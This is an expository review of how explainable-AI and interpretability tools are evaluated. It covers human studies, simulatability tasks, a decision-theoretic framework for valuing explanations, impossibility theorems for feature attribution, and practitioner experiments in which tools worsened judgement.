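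Another objection is that the 18,254 papers include some that never claimed to help a human user. A scientist may use an explanation method to discover how a natural system works, and other experts can check the discovery directly. Suh and colleagues accept that such papers probably don't need a human study. They believe such papers are a small minority but did not count them. The 237 papers they read are a fairer basis for comparison because all of them at least mention people in connection with testing or feedback. Of these, 109 (46%) had no human study. Some of the 109 presented their method as explainable by design. Others trained a model on human data, or compared its explanations with human labels, without checking whether anyone understood the result.

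Even the 128 papers with a human study include some weak tests. Thirteen do not say how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable, or had them choose between the new method and an alternative with obvious flaws, such as grammatical errors.

### Ease of use, and people with nothing at stake

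Even a test with people may not measure whether a tool does its job. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools for dealing with ethical issues in AI development, including checklists, documentation templates and software for testing whether a model is fair. The study distinguishes usability, which is how easily people can use a tool, from effectiveness, which is how far using it brings about the intended outcome. Most of the evaluations measured usability, usually in small qualitative studies in a lab.

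Engineers may find a template for documenting datasets easy to fill in, but one of its purposes is to make people less likely to misuse the data. To test that, researchers would have to compare how people use data with and without the template, and Berman and colleagues point out that accepted measures of this may not exist yet. Interpretability tools have a similar problem, because an easy-to-read chart may not stop people from approving a faulty model.

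Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted only 12 of 41 papers that tested a system on the domain experts who were its intended users (elsewhere they give the total as 37). Many of the others recruited crowd workers, who do short paid tasks on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. In some studies these workers decided which students a university should admit, or judged whether a criminal would reoffend. They have no such role in real life, nothing happens to them if they are wrong, and they earn more per hour by finishing quickly.

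Ziadeh and Knoche use this to explain why studies disagree about automation bias, the tendency to accept an AI system's recommendation over one's own judgement. Nine of the studies they reviewed found it and four did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, whereas all four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. This pattern makes it risky to assume that doctors or loan officers would behave like crowd workers, but it does not show that motivation is the reason, since experts also know more about the subject. Ziadeh and Knoche also note that most of the studies that found bias asked for predictions about the future, which are harder than judgements about the present. Thirteen studies are too few to separate these explanations.

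### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers most often measure interpretability by asking people to predict a model's behaviour, according to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021). This proxy task is called simulability or simulatability. The idea is that someone who understands the rules a model follows can apply them to a case they have not seen.

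Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two versions of the task. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. In both versions, the researcher compares people's accuracy with and without explanations.

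Suppose a model approves or rejects loan applications, and participants predict its decision on 40 of them. Without explanations, they predict 26 correctly on average, or 65%. With explanations, they predict 30 correctly, or 75%. The explanation method's score is the difference, 10 percentage points. Some researchers divide instead of subtracting, which gives 0.75 / 0.65 ≈ 1.15. A ratio of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

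Now suppose the model approves an applicant who will default. A participant who predicts "approve" gets a point for matching the model. The score does not show whether the participant would have spotted the mistake or objected to the loan.

The task is also easy to set up badly. LIME displays the model's predicted probability along with its list of features, so anyone who sees a LIME explanation for a case can read off the model's prediction. People can also ignore the model and guess the correct answer instead. One of Hase and Bansal's models was right about 83% of the time, so a person who knew all the correct answers would have predicted its output with about 83% accuracy without learning anything about the model.

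To rule out these shortcuts, Hase and Bansal explained one set of cases and tested people on another. They chose test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, which meant that giving the correct answer every time would do no better than chance. Participants had to answer every question, and the researchers measured their accuracy before giving them any explanations. Hase and Bansal describe their experiment as the first to combine all these precautions.

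### Small gains from explanations

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether a film review was positive, and the other predicted income from the Adult dataset, which Kaur and colleagues also used. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME's weighted list of features
- a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the prediction very likely
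- a series of edits that would change the prediction
- a similar example from the training data
- a combination of the other four

In the forward test, a student studied 16 cases with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for up to 32 new cases. The student then reviewed the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new cases again.

In 2,166 responses, only LIME on the income data clearly helped across both versions of the task. It raised accuracy by 11 points from a baseline of about 71%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. On film reviews, LIME's gain was 1 point. Similar training examples raised accuracy by about 10 points in counterfactual simulation, but no method had a clear effect in forward simulation when the researchers combined both datasets.

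The model judged one film review positive, and the rule-based explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. An altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model judged it negative. The rule covers only what the model does when "bittersweet" is present, so it could not show what the model would do without that word. After the students had seen one of the explanations, only 7 of 13 responses correctly predicted the model's judgment of the altered review.

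These estimates are rough. Each combination of method and dataset had only about four tests, so an improvement of several points could have gone undetected. Only two of Hase and Bansal's 20 such comparisons were significant, about one more than expected by chance.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model gave its answer. They gave high ratings to the combination of four methods, including 5.1 out of 7 on the income data, where it improved accuracy by 0.3 points. Overall, Hase and Bansal found no sign that students did better on the cases whose explanations they rated more highly. They caution that ratings and performance could still be related. If they aren't, asking people whether an explanation is good won't show whether it helps them.

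*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger experiment, which used images to test six heatmap methods, including saliency maps, on 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants studied examples of the model's predictions, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its answers for new images that had no heatmaps. The researchers gave each method to a separate group because people who see the same images first without explanations and then with them may improve just through practice. The students in the earlier experiment worked in that order, so practice could explain some of their gains.

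The score they used, utility, is a ratio like the 1.15 in the loan example:

utility = accuracy of people who learned with explanations / accuracy of people who learned without them

They averaged this over three sessions. An extra control group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture and were unrelated to the model.

| Pictures | What the heatmaps could reveal | Accuracy without explanations | Utility of the six methods | Utility of the control heatmaps |
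|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | The model relies on the background, such as snow | 62% | 1.06 to 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Leaves | How the model tells apart kinds of leaf that look alike to non-experts | 75% | 1.05 to 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Everyday objects, half of them misclassified | Why an accurate model makes mistakes | 60% | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.94 |

A method called Grad-CAM produced the best result, raising accuracy on the huskies and wolves from about 62% to 82%. On the everyday objects, it had the lowest score of all, 0.90. With 30 people per group, a score slightly below 1 could be due to chance, but none of the six methods helped on these pictures.

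Heatmaps may work for telling huskies from wolves because people only need to know which part of the image the model uses. If it uses the snow, they have found the problem. When a model mistakes one object for another, it may be using the right part of the image, and the heatmap does not show which feature it used there. Colin and colleagues found some support for this explanation, since the methods tended to fail when their heatmaps were complicated or when it was hard to tell which feature in the highlighted area mattered.

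They also calculated standard faithfulness scores, which measure how much a model's output changes when researchers remove the pixels a heatmap marks as important. None of these scores predicted whether the heatmaps would be useful to people. Many papers without a human study use faithfulness scores as their main evidence, and this result weakens the case for treating the scores as a substitute for a human study.

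### Predicting the model well and correcting it badly

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested simulation and decision-making in the same people. In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, they asked members of the public to estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help. They published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

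Everyone saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each one and the same predictions from the model, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the model was presented. Some people saw a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used all eight. Within each group, some could see how the model calculated its price and others could not.

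The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practising on ten apartments, those with a model moved on to twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were odd, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's price for them was much too high.

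People who could see the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so it was the most interpretable version by the standard of forward simulation. Testing only simulation would have missed two other results. These people did not follow the model's predictions on ordinary apartments more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did, although doing so would have helped them because the model's estimates were more accurate than theirs. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see a model's workings corrected its mistakes less than people with a black box did.

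Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought the extra numbers might have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and their later experiments support this. In the third, people gave their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its errors better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of the transparent models almost disappeared. The problem was probably that people saw a screen full of coefficients when they needed to look at the apartment, rather than transparency itself. However, the model was a simple sum, and people might behave differently with more complex models or with their own money at risk.

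### Whether the proxy task predicts the real one

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the proxy task itself in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. They built a simulated AI system that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food, and made it wrong in a quarter of cases. The system explained its judgements with either four pictures of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

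In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide about 24 plates. In the other, 102 people made the decisions themselves for the same plates. Of these, 18 worked without the AI, 19 saw its recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw its recommendations with one kind of explanation for half the plates and the other kind for the rest.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Making the decision |
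|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

A designer who relied on the prediction task would have concluded that people prefer the pictures and that both explanations work equally well. When people made the decisions themselves, they preferred the ingredients but caught more of the AI's errors with the pictures, so their ratings on the real task were misleading too.

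Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, because they cannot answer without it. Someone who just wants to judge a plate of food can accept the recommendation without studying the explanation. The researchers then asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the real task while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight of them preferred the pictures, as people had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention than usual. If so, studies that use this method to observe people at work may overstate how careful they are.

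The experiment is better evidence for the warning about proxy tasks than for showing pictures instead of ingredients. When the AI was right, people were slightly less accurate with the pictures (78% versus 81%). Since the AI was right three quarters of the time, overall accuracy comes to about 74% with pictures and 73% with ingredients. Both are close to the 75% that people would have scored by accepting every recommendation. The pictures would be useful mainly where missing an error does more harm than rejecting good advice.

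Participants were also poor judges of fat content. Those without an AI answered 46% of two-choice questions correctly, no better than guessing. A dietitian might use the explanations differently. The two experiments also differed in other ways, since people in the prediction task knew the true fat content and earned $2 instead of $5. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so the reversal in preferences was probably not due to chance. The repeat experiments do not show how much of the reversal is due to the task rather than these other differences.

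### Tests of tools for language models

Researchers have adapted the simulation task to language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes work by Limpijankit and colleagues, who extended counterfactual simulation to longer generated answers and found that explanations helped more on tasks that require skill than on those that require knowledge. Testing is cheaper if a second language model makes the predictions instead of a person, but the paper warns that this model can bypass the explanations. If it can work out the answer from the question alone, a high score is not evidence that the explanation was good.

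Researchers still mostly test tools for looking inside language models with small studies of usability and comprehension. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that combines three kinds of analysis, with displays ranging from heatmaps of influential words to diagrams of how information flows through a model. Another AI system describes each chart in plain language, and the software checks these descriptions against the underlying data. Between 87% and 100% of the claims passed, depending on the type of analysis.

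Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried ELIA for about an hour. They rated its pages for qualities such as clarity and ease of use, and answered three multiple-choice questions on each of the three analyses. Novices got 95% right on average and experts 100%, a gap of less than half a question out of nine. Experience had no statistically significant relationship with score. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the tool reduced barriers to understanding.

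The scores are weak evidence for this conclusion. Nearly everyone got nearly everything right, so the questions may have been too easy to separate novices from experts. No group answered them without the AI's descriptions, so it isn't clear that the descriptions helped. Eidt and Feldhus also report that participants often relied on the person running the session for context, and an ordinary user would not have that help.

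*PatchLens* includes a better-controlled study of a teaching tool of the same name. The tool shows which words a language model favours at each stage of its processing. Users can also move part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another and see whether the answer changes. Of 61 people with no formal background in AI, 32 used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how these models are built. Everyone then answered 13 multiple-choice questions and rated how well they could explain nine topics.

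| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Mental effort out of 10 | 7 | 8 |

The first two rows give averages and the third gives medians. PatchLens users scored lower but rated their understanding slightly higher. Neither difference is clear. The 95% interval for the gap in scores runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers to 0.34 more, and a quarter of that gap comes from one question that used the term "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial does not teach. PatchLens users reported clearly less mental effort, so a study that measured only how people experienced the tools would have favoured PatchLens.

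Within each group, however, people who rated their understanding more highly also tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. This doesn't contradict the result from Hase and Bansal's students, who were rating explanations and not their own knowledge. People may have some idea of how much they know compared with others and still be unable to tell which tool or explanation helped them. The study could not measure how much either tool helped, because it didn't test people before they used a tool and had no group without one.

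## How much an explanation could improve a decision

A comparison group without the tool shows whether an explanation helped, but not how much help was possible. Three more correct decisions out of 100 is a poor result if 30 more were possible, but a good one if only 4 were. Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to work out how much an explanation could improve decisions. They argue that an explanation is valuable only if it leads to better outcomes in a well-defined task, so researchers who propose a new method should name the task and say how they expect people to use the explanation.

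### Describing a use as a decision

A decision task, in this framework, has four parts:

- the possible states of the world, such as whether a loan applicant will repay
- the actions a person can take, such as approving or refusing the loan
- a utility function u(a, s), which gives a score to action a when the true state is s
- a prior, which is the probability of each state before the person learns anything about the case

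The person then receives information about the case, which Hullman and colleagues call a signal. It can include the applicant's features, the model's prediction and an explanation. The researcher also needs data showing how often each signal occurs with each state.

The utility function matters because it determines which errors are worth preventing. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor who orders a biopsy loses nothing if the patient has the disease and 100 points if the patient is healthy. A doctor who doesn't order one loses 10 points either way. If the probability of disease is p, ordering a biopsy loses 100(1 − p) points on average, so it is better only when p is above 0.9. An explanation that corrects the doctor's estimate from 0.3 to 0.6 has no value in this task, because the doctor would skip the biopsy in both cases. A hospital that assigned a larger loss to a missed disease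 would have a lower threshold, and the same explanation might then be worth a lot.

To find the best possible score, Hullman and colleagues imagine an ideal agent. This agent knows how often every signal goes with every state, uses the signal to calculate the probability of each state, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its average score with a signal V is

R(V) = E_v [ max_a E[ u(a, s) | V = v ] ]

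The inner part gives the expected utility of an action for one particular signal v. The agent picks the best action for that signal, and the outer average runs over all the signals that occur. An agent with no signal must choose one action for every case, so its score is

R(∅) = max_a E[ u(a, s) ]

### The three values of an explanation

Suppose 100 people apply to a bank for a loan, and 60 of them would repay. Each correct decision scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average score is simply accuracy. An ideal agent that knows only the prior approves everyone and is right 60 times. The application forms make it possible to do better, because they divide the applicants into two groups:

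| | Would repay | Would default | Best action | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 55 | 5 | Approve | 55 |
| Irregular income | 5 | 35 | Refuse | 35 |

An ideal agent that reads the forms decides correctly for 90 applicants. It gets the other ten wrong because nothing on the forms distinguishes them from the rest of their group.

The bank's loan officers read the same forms but make only 75 correct decisions. They approve 65 people, 50 of whom would repay, and refuse 35, of whom 25 would default. An ideal agent that saw only the officers' decisions could do no better than copy them, since most of the people they approve would repay and most of those they refuse would not. Assume that showing the officers a model's prediction makes no difference, but that adding an explanation raises their score to 78. Writing X for the features, H for the officers' own decisions and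 B for the score people actually achieve, the three values are:

theoretic value = R(X) − R(∅) = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30

human-complementary value = R(H, X) − R(H) = 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15

behavioural value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation) = 0.78 − 0.75 = 0.03

The theoretic value is the most anyone could gain from information about individual cases. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people's own decisions do not already capture. (The calculation assumes that the officers know nothing useful beyond the forms. If they had also met the applicants, R(H, X) could be higher than 0.90.) The behavioural value is the measured effect of giving people the explanation, which here is a fifth of the human-complementary value.

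Only the behavioural value requires an experiment with explanations. Hullman and colleagues recommend calculating the other two values first and looking for a different task if either is small. In their house-price example, the features (year of construction, number of bedrooms and building material) reduced an ideal agent's average error by 24.2 percentage points compared with the prior alone. They reduced it by only 9 points for an agent that already had people's own price estimates. Someone who saw only the larger figure would expect too much from an explanation.

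The behavioural value can be negative, since an explanation can make decisions worse. It can also exceed the theoretic value. For example, if the loan officers had made only 50 correct decisions, fewer than they would have made by approving everyone, and an explanation had raised this to 85, the gain would be 0.35.

### Why an ideal agent does not need the explanation

The formula for the theoretic value contains the features but not the explanation. Hullman and colleagues justify this with a result they call Proposition 1. If the explanation Z comes from a fixed calculation on the features X and the prediction Ŷ, then

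R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The explanation cannot lower an ideal agent's score, because the agent can ignore it. It cannot raise the score either, because an agent that has the features and the prediction can calculate the explanation itself. The formal proof relies on a 1953 theorem by Blackwell about when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision. By the same reasoning, an ideal agent that has the features gains nothing from the model's prediction.

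An explanation of this kind can therefore help only people who fall short of the ideal. Hullman and colleagues describe two ways it could help them. If a person misjudges what the features imply, a short list of the important ones may make the calculation easier. If a person has sound beliefs but too little time to act on them consistently, the explanation may help them decide whether to accept the model's prediction, by letting them compare the reasons given for it with what they know. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can't make that comparison and needs direct information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

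Hullman concludes in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that changing the explanation method does not change the best possible score, which is a property of the task. Replacing SHAP with LIME would leave the bank's best possible score at 0.90, but it could change how close the officers come to it.

The proposition assumes that the model is the same in every case. SHAP software runs the model on many altered inputs as well as the original, but with a fixed model it still follows a fixed procedure, so the proof holds. The proposition can fail when the model itself is unknown. Suppose an auditor must determine whether a developer trained a language model on toxic comments. A model trained on such comments and one trained without them may give the same polite answer to a prompt, so even an ideal agent cannot tell them apart from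 the prompt and answer alone. But if an SAE detects a feature for insults in only one of the models, the agent can use that explanation to tell them apart. Because the same input and output now come with different explanations, the explanation cannot be calculated from them, and R(X, Ŷ, Z) can be higher than R(X, Ŷ).

Hullman writes that an explanation can at best help people extract information already implicit in a model's inputs and outputs. This claim is too strong for audits, even though the post's main example is an SAE audit. Tools that look inside a model appeal to auditors because they might reveal something the outputs do not.

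### Detecting fake reviews and judging sentiment

In a later version of their paper (2026), Hullman and colleagues applied these measures to data from earlier experiments. In one, reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), Mechanical Turk workers tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half the reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other workers had invented the rest. Each participant judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer. Separate groups of 80 received different kinds of help from a simple model that was right about 87% of the time.

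| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The prediction and a heatmap of the ten most important words | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the model was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

This task leaves plenty of room for an explanation to help. Guessing from the prior gives 50% accuracy, and an ideal agent that can read the reviews must reach at least 87%, since the model does so from the text alone. Hullman and colleagues put the behavioural value of the explanations at 0.07 to 0.10 over showing the prediction alone. But even highlighting ten random words helped, although the highlights contained no information about whether the review was genuine.

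The likely reason is that any kind of highlighting made people follow the model more often. Lai and Tan report that participants agreed with it on 78.7% of reviews with real heatmaps and 73.4% with random ones. Someone who follows the model on a share t of the reviews, with no idea which predictions are right, will on average have an accuracy of

0.87t + 0.13(1 − t)

For t = 0.787 this comes to 71.2%, compared with the 72.5% that people with real heatmaps achieved. Skill at telling the model's correct predictions from its errors could therefore account for only about one percentage point. Participants would have scored higher by accepting every prediction. Their accuracy was close to chance when they worked alone, so they had little knowledge to check an explanation against.

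The behavioural value correctly measures how much people's decisions improved, but it does not show that the explanation informed them. If the model had been less accurate than its users, the same push towards agreement would have made their decisions worse. To separate the effect of information from that of persuasion, researchers need a control such as the random heatmap.

In the sentiment task, which uses data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people judged, with advice from an AI, whether reviews were positive or negative. The behavioural value of the explanations was about zero. Most people can already tell whether a review is positive, so this result does not by itself mean that the explanations were bad. The human-complementary value helps interpret it by measuring how much of the information in the reviews people were still missing.

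These ceilings are harder to estimate than the bank's because every review is different, so an agent that knew the answers could memorise them all and appear perfect. Hullman and colleagues avoid this by sorting similar reviews into groups and checking that the agent does at most 0.01 worse on data it has not seen. The resulting score is the best possible for someone who knows only which group a review belongs to. They warn that people who read the full reviews, as the participants in these experiments did, may have extra information, in which case the score is not a strict upper limit.

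### An audit with a language model as the auditor

Hullman and colleagues also tried the framework on the kind of audit that strains Proposition 1. They trained one language model on toxic internet comments and another on non-toxic ones, then randomly assigned one of the two to each test prompt. The auditor saw the prompt and the model's output, and judged whether the model was toxic. In some versions the auditor also saw one to five SAE features, each with a short plain-language description. The language model Qwen3-14B wrote these descriptions and acted as the auditor.

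The SAE features raised the auditor's accuracy by at most 0.04. This is weak evidence of how a person would do, and descriptions that a model wrote itself may be unusually easy for it to use. Some of the small gain may also be due to the wording of the instructions, because only those that came with the SAE features began by telling Qwen that it was a security analyst examining a language model.

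The audit also shows that the formula for the theoretic value can mislead if X is defined too narrowly. Because prompts were assigned to models at random, the prompt carries no information about the model. If X includes only the prompt, R(X) equals R(∅) and the theoretic value is zero, even though the auditor can still learn something from the output. Hullman and colleagues' estimation method partly avoids this problem by separating cases that have different predictions or different kinds of explanation. But the ceiling then depends on what the tool can detect, so a better tool could raise it.

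Hullman argues that a study should at least tell participants the possible states, the actions, the scoring rule and the prior. Otherwise they may reasonably solve a different problem from the one the researcher is scoring. *Minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) reports that only 6 of 35 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find biased behaviour gave participants enough information to identify the best decision. The instructions to Qwen also omitted the prior and the scoring rule, and they asked whether the model was "toxic/harmful", which is not quite the same as asking whether its training data were toxic or harmful.

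### Questions that some methods cannot answer

The loan officers knew less than the ideal agent, and training might narrow that gap. For some questions, however, the explanation does not contain the answer, and no amount of training will help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for two questions that people often bring to SHAP:

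- Would raising this feature raise the model's score?
- Does the model respond to changes in this feature at all, near this case?

Suppose a model uses only income, its average score is 0.5, and an applicant who earns £30,000 scores 0.7. SHAP values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, so the value for income is 0.2. The score could rise or fall as income goes above £30,000, and the average could be 0.5 in either case because scores at other incomes could offset the change. Even an applicant who understands SHAP perfectly therefore cannot tell from the 0.2 whether earning more would help.

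Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any case and any feature, as long as the type of model is flexible enough. Their theorem covers every method that is complete, meaning that its values add up as in the example, and linear, meaning that when a model simply adds up separate effects, the method treats each feature as if it were alone. SHAP meets both conditions. So does Integrated Gradients, which measures how sensitive the model is at points between a reference input and the actual case. Whatever rule a person uses to read the values,

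specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when the model lacks it, both for the models on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each.

The theorem applies to models that can bend in different ways in different places, as ordinary neural networks can, but not to linear models, for which these methods give correct answers. It also covers only the worst case, so a positive SHAP value may often point in the right direction in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on both questions in almost every test. LIME and gradient-based methods, which use only the model's behavior near a given case, sometimes did much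 better on tabular data but not on images.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's results. The values do not support that conclusion in general. A safer method is to change the input and run the model again. For example, the bank can enter an income of £45,000 to find out what the model would do if the applicant earned that much. Broader questions take more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten features, with no false alarms and more than a 90% chance of detecting a response. The calculation assumes a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change.

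Other users want to know how the model will treat similar cases. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model might predict for other cases, beyond what the user could tell from the prediction. They prove that SHAP values are informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. The same is true of rules that have exceptions and counterfactuals that may not be the nearest ones. SHAP is uninformative even for GAMs if their curves can be arbitrarily jagged, because the height of a curve at one point does not show where it goes next. Users who can see the whole curve do not have this problem. Günther and colleagues suggest also telling users how simple or stable the model is, which can make the same explanation informative.

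A further limit affects rankings of closely related features, such as income and monthly spending. Training on the same data can produce one model that relies more on income and an equally good one that relies more on spending. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation. A ranking that is faithful to each model must put income first for one and spending first for the other, so it is not stable. A stable ranking must be wrong about one of the models. The only other option is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. Users may want to know which feature "really" matters more, but the data do not determine this.

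### Exploration without a fixed decision

The main objection to the framework is that people often use these tools without a decision in mind. A data scientist may look through charts for anything odd, and a researcher may use an SAE to find concepts that nobody has named. Neither can list the possible states in advance or say what the right answer is, so they have nothing to put into the formulas. The impossibility theorems also matter less for these uses. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations may not be a big problem for exploring data or debugging code, where a misleading hint does little harm if someone checks it afterwards.

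Hullman and colleagues say that when a developer explores what concepts a model has learned, a researcher could score either the number of distinct concepts the developer identifies or the resulting improvement in the model. They consider the improvement more convincing evidence. Measuring improvement works when exploration leads to a measurable change within the study, but a discovery may be useful only years later or in a different project.

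If the only uncertainty is how to score the decision, they propose calculating the theoretic value for a family of utility functions and reporting the lowest result. This can be a severe test. If one default costs the bank as much as it earns from 20 good loans, the bank should lend only to people with at least a 95% chance of repaying. In the example, even applicants with a steady income have only a 92% chance, so the bank would refuse everyone with or without the forms, and the theoretic value would fall from 0.30 to zero.

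Hullman and colleagues concede that their approach may not suit some decisions, such as investing in an unusual start-up, where past data may be a poor guide. Readers of *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post in which Hullman presents the framework, raised other cases. A radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may reasonably refuse to use a black box, however accurate, and an explanation could make its use acceptable. Another reader imagined an AI counsellor that correctly predicts that a student would regret studying physics because the department mistreats women. If told the reason, some students might enrol anyway out of indignation. The explanation would have made their decision worse by the counsellor's measure, but they would have chosen according to their own values. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the formal task leaves out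 something people care about, but added that researchers often struggle to state clear goals even for tasks with an obvious measure of success.

Researchers can plant faults, as Kaur and colleagues did with the altered ages, so that exploration has a known answer. The same design could measure a behavioural value if it included a comparison group without the tool. The design can cover only the kinds of fault researchers thought of, so it cannot measure how well a tool reveals problems nobody expected.

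## Experiments in which practitioners check a model

An explanation tool can leave people worse at judging a model than they would have been without it. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 machine-learning practitioners the same five questions about a dataset and a model. People without a tool got 59% right, and people with one got between 41% and 44%. Other researchers have planted faults in models to test whether explanations help people find them, with mixed results.

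### Five groups and five questions

Kaur and colleagues registered their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data. They recruited through social media, messaging platforms and mailing lists, and accepted people who rated their experience of machine learning at 2 or more on a scale from 0 to 7. On average, participants had practised machine learning for a little over three years. Each belonged to one of five groups:

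- no interpretability tool (25 people)
- a GAM with its charts (24)
- SHAP charts for a LightGBM model (25)
- Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard, running on the GAM (22)
- Google's What-If Tool, running on LightGBM with SHAP (23)

The GAM and SHAP groups had fixed charts. The two dashboards showed much of the same information but also let users filter the data, compare people, and edit a person's features to see whether the prediction changed. The group without a tool had an XGBoost model, similar to LightGBM, and had to find or write code for most of the charts they wanted.

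Everyone worked with the Adult Income dataset, including two of the faults from the sessions that Kaur and colleagues ran in 2020: the altered ages and the redundant columns about education. They explored the data and model in a notebook and answered these questions in an online survey:

- Which feature would you remove if you had to remove one?
- Which range of ages is most likely to go with a high income?
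- What did the model predict for this person, and why?
- Why did the model misclassify this person?
- Which change to this person's features would raise the prediction to over $50,000?

### Answer options that detect satisficing

Kaur and colleagues expected the charts to encourage satisficing, which means stopping at an answer that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. To detect it, they gave each question five answer options of different kinds. For the question about what the model predicted, people with a tool saw a chart of each feature's contribution for one person, with the prediction itself cropped out. They chose from these options:

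| Answer | Kind of answer |
|---|---|
| Over $50,000, because most features have a positive influence and together they outweigh the negative ones | Accurate |
| Over $50,000, because this person's values are ones that raise income in the charts of single features | Plausible and accurate |
| $50,000 or less, because the intercept has a large negative influence | Wrong, but tempting to someone who glances at the chart |
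| $50,000 or less, because the person has never married | Wrong, but tempting to someone who relies on common assumptions |
| $50,000 or less, because the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones | Wrong |

The reliable way to answer is to add up all the contributions. The intercept is the constant that the model adds for everyone, so its negative bar alone does not determine the answer. A person who notices that bar first may still answer from it alone. Someone who assumes that unmarried people earn less may not study the chart at all.

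Kaur and colleagues counted the first two kinds of answer as correct, so random guessing would give an average score of 40%. The people with tools scored barely higher.

| | No tool | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59% | 44% | 42% | 41% | 42% |
| Minutes spent on the questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
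| Hints used (out of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

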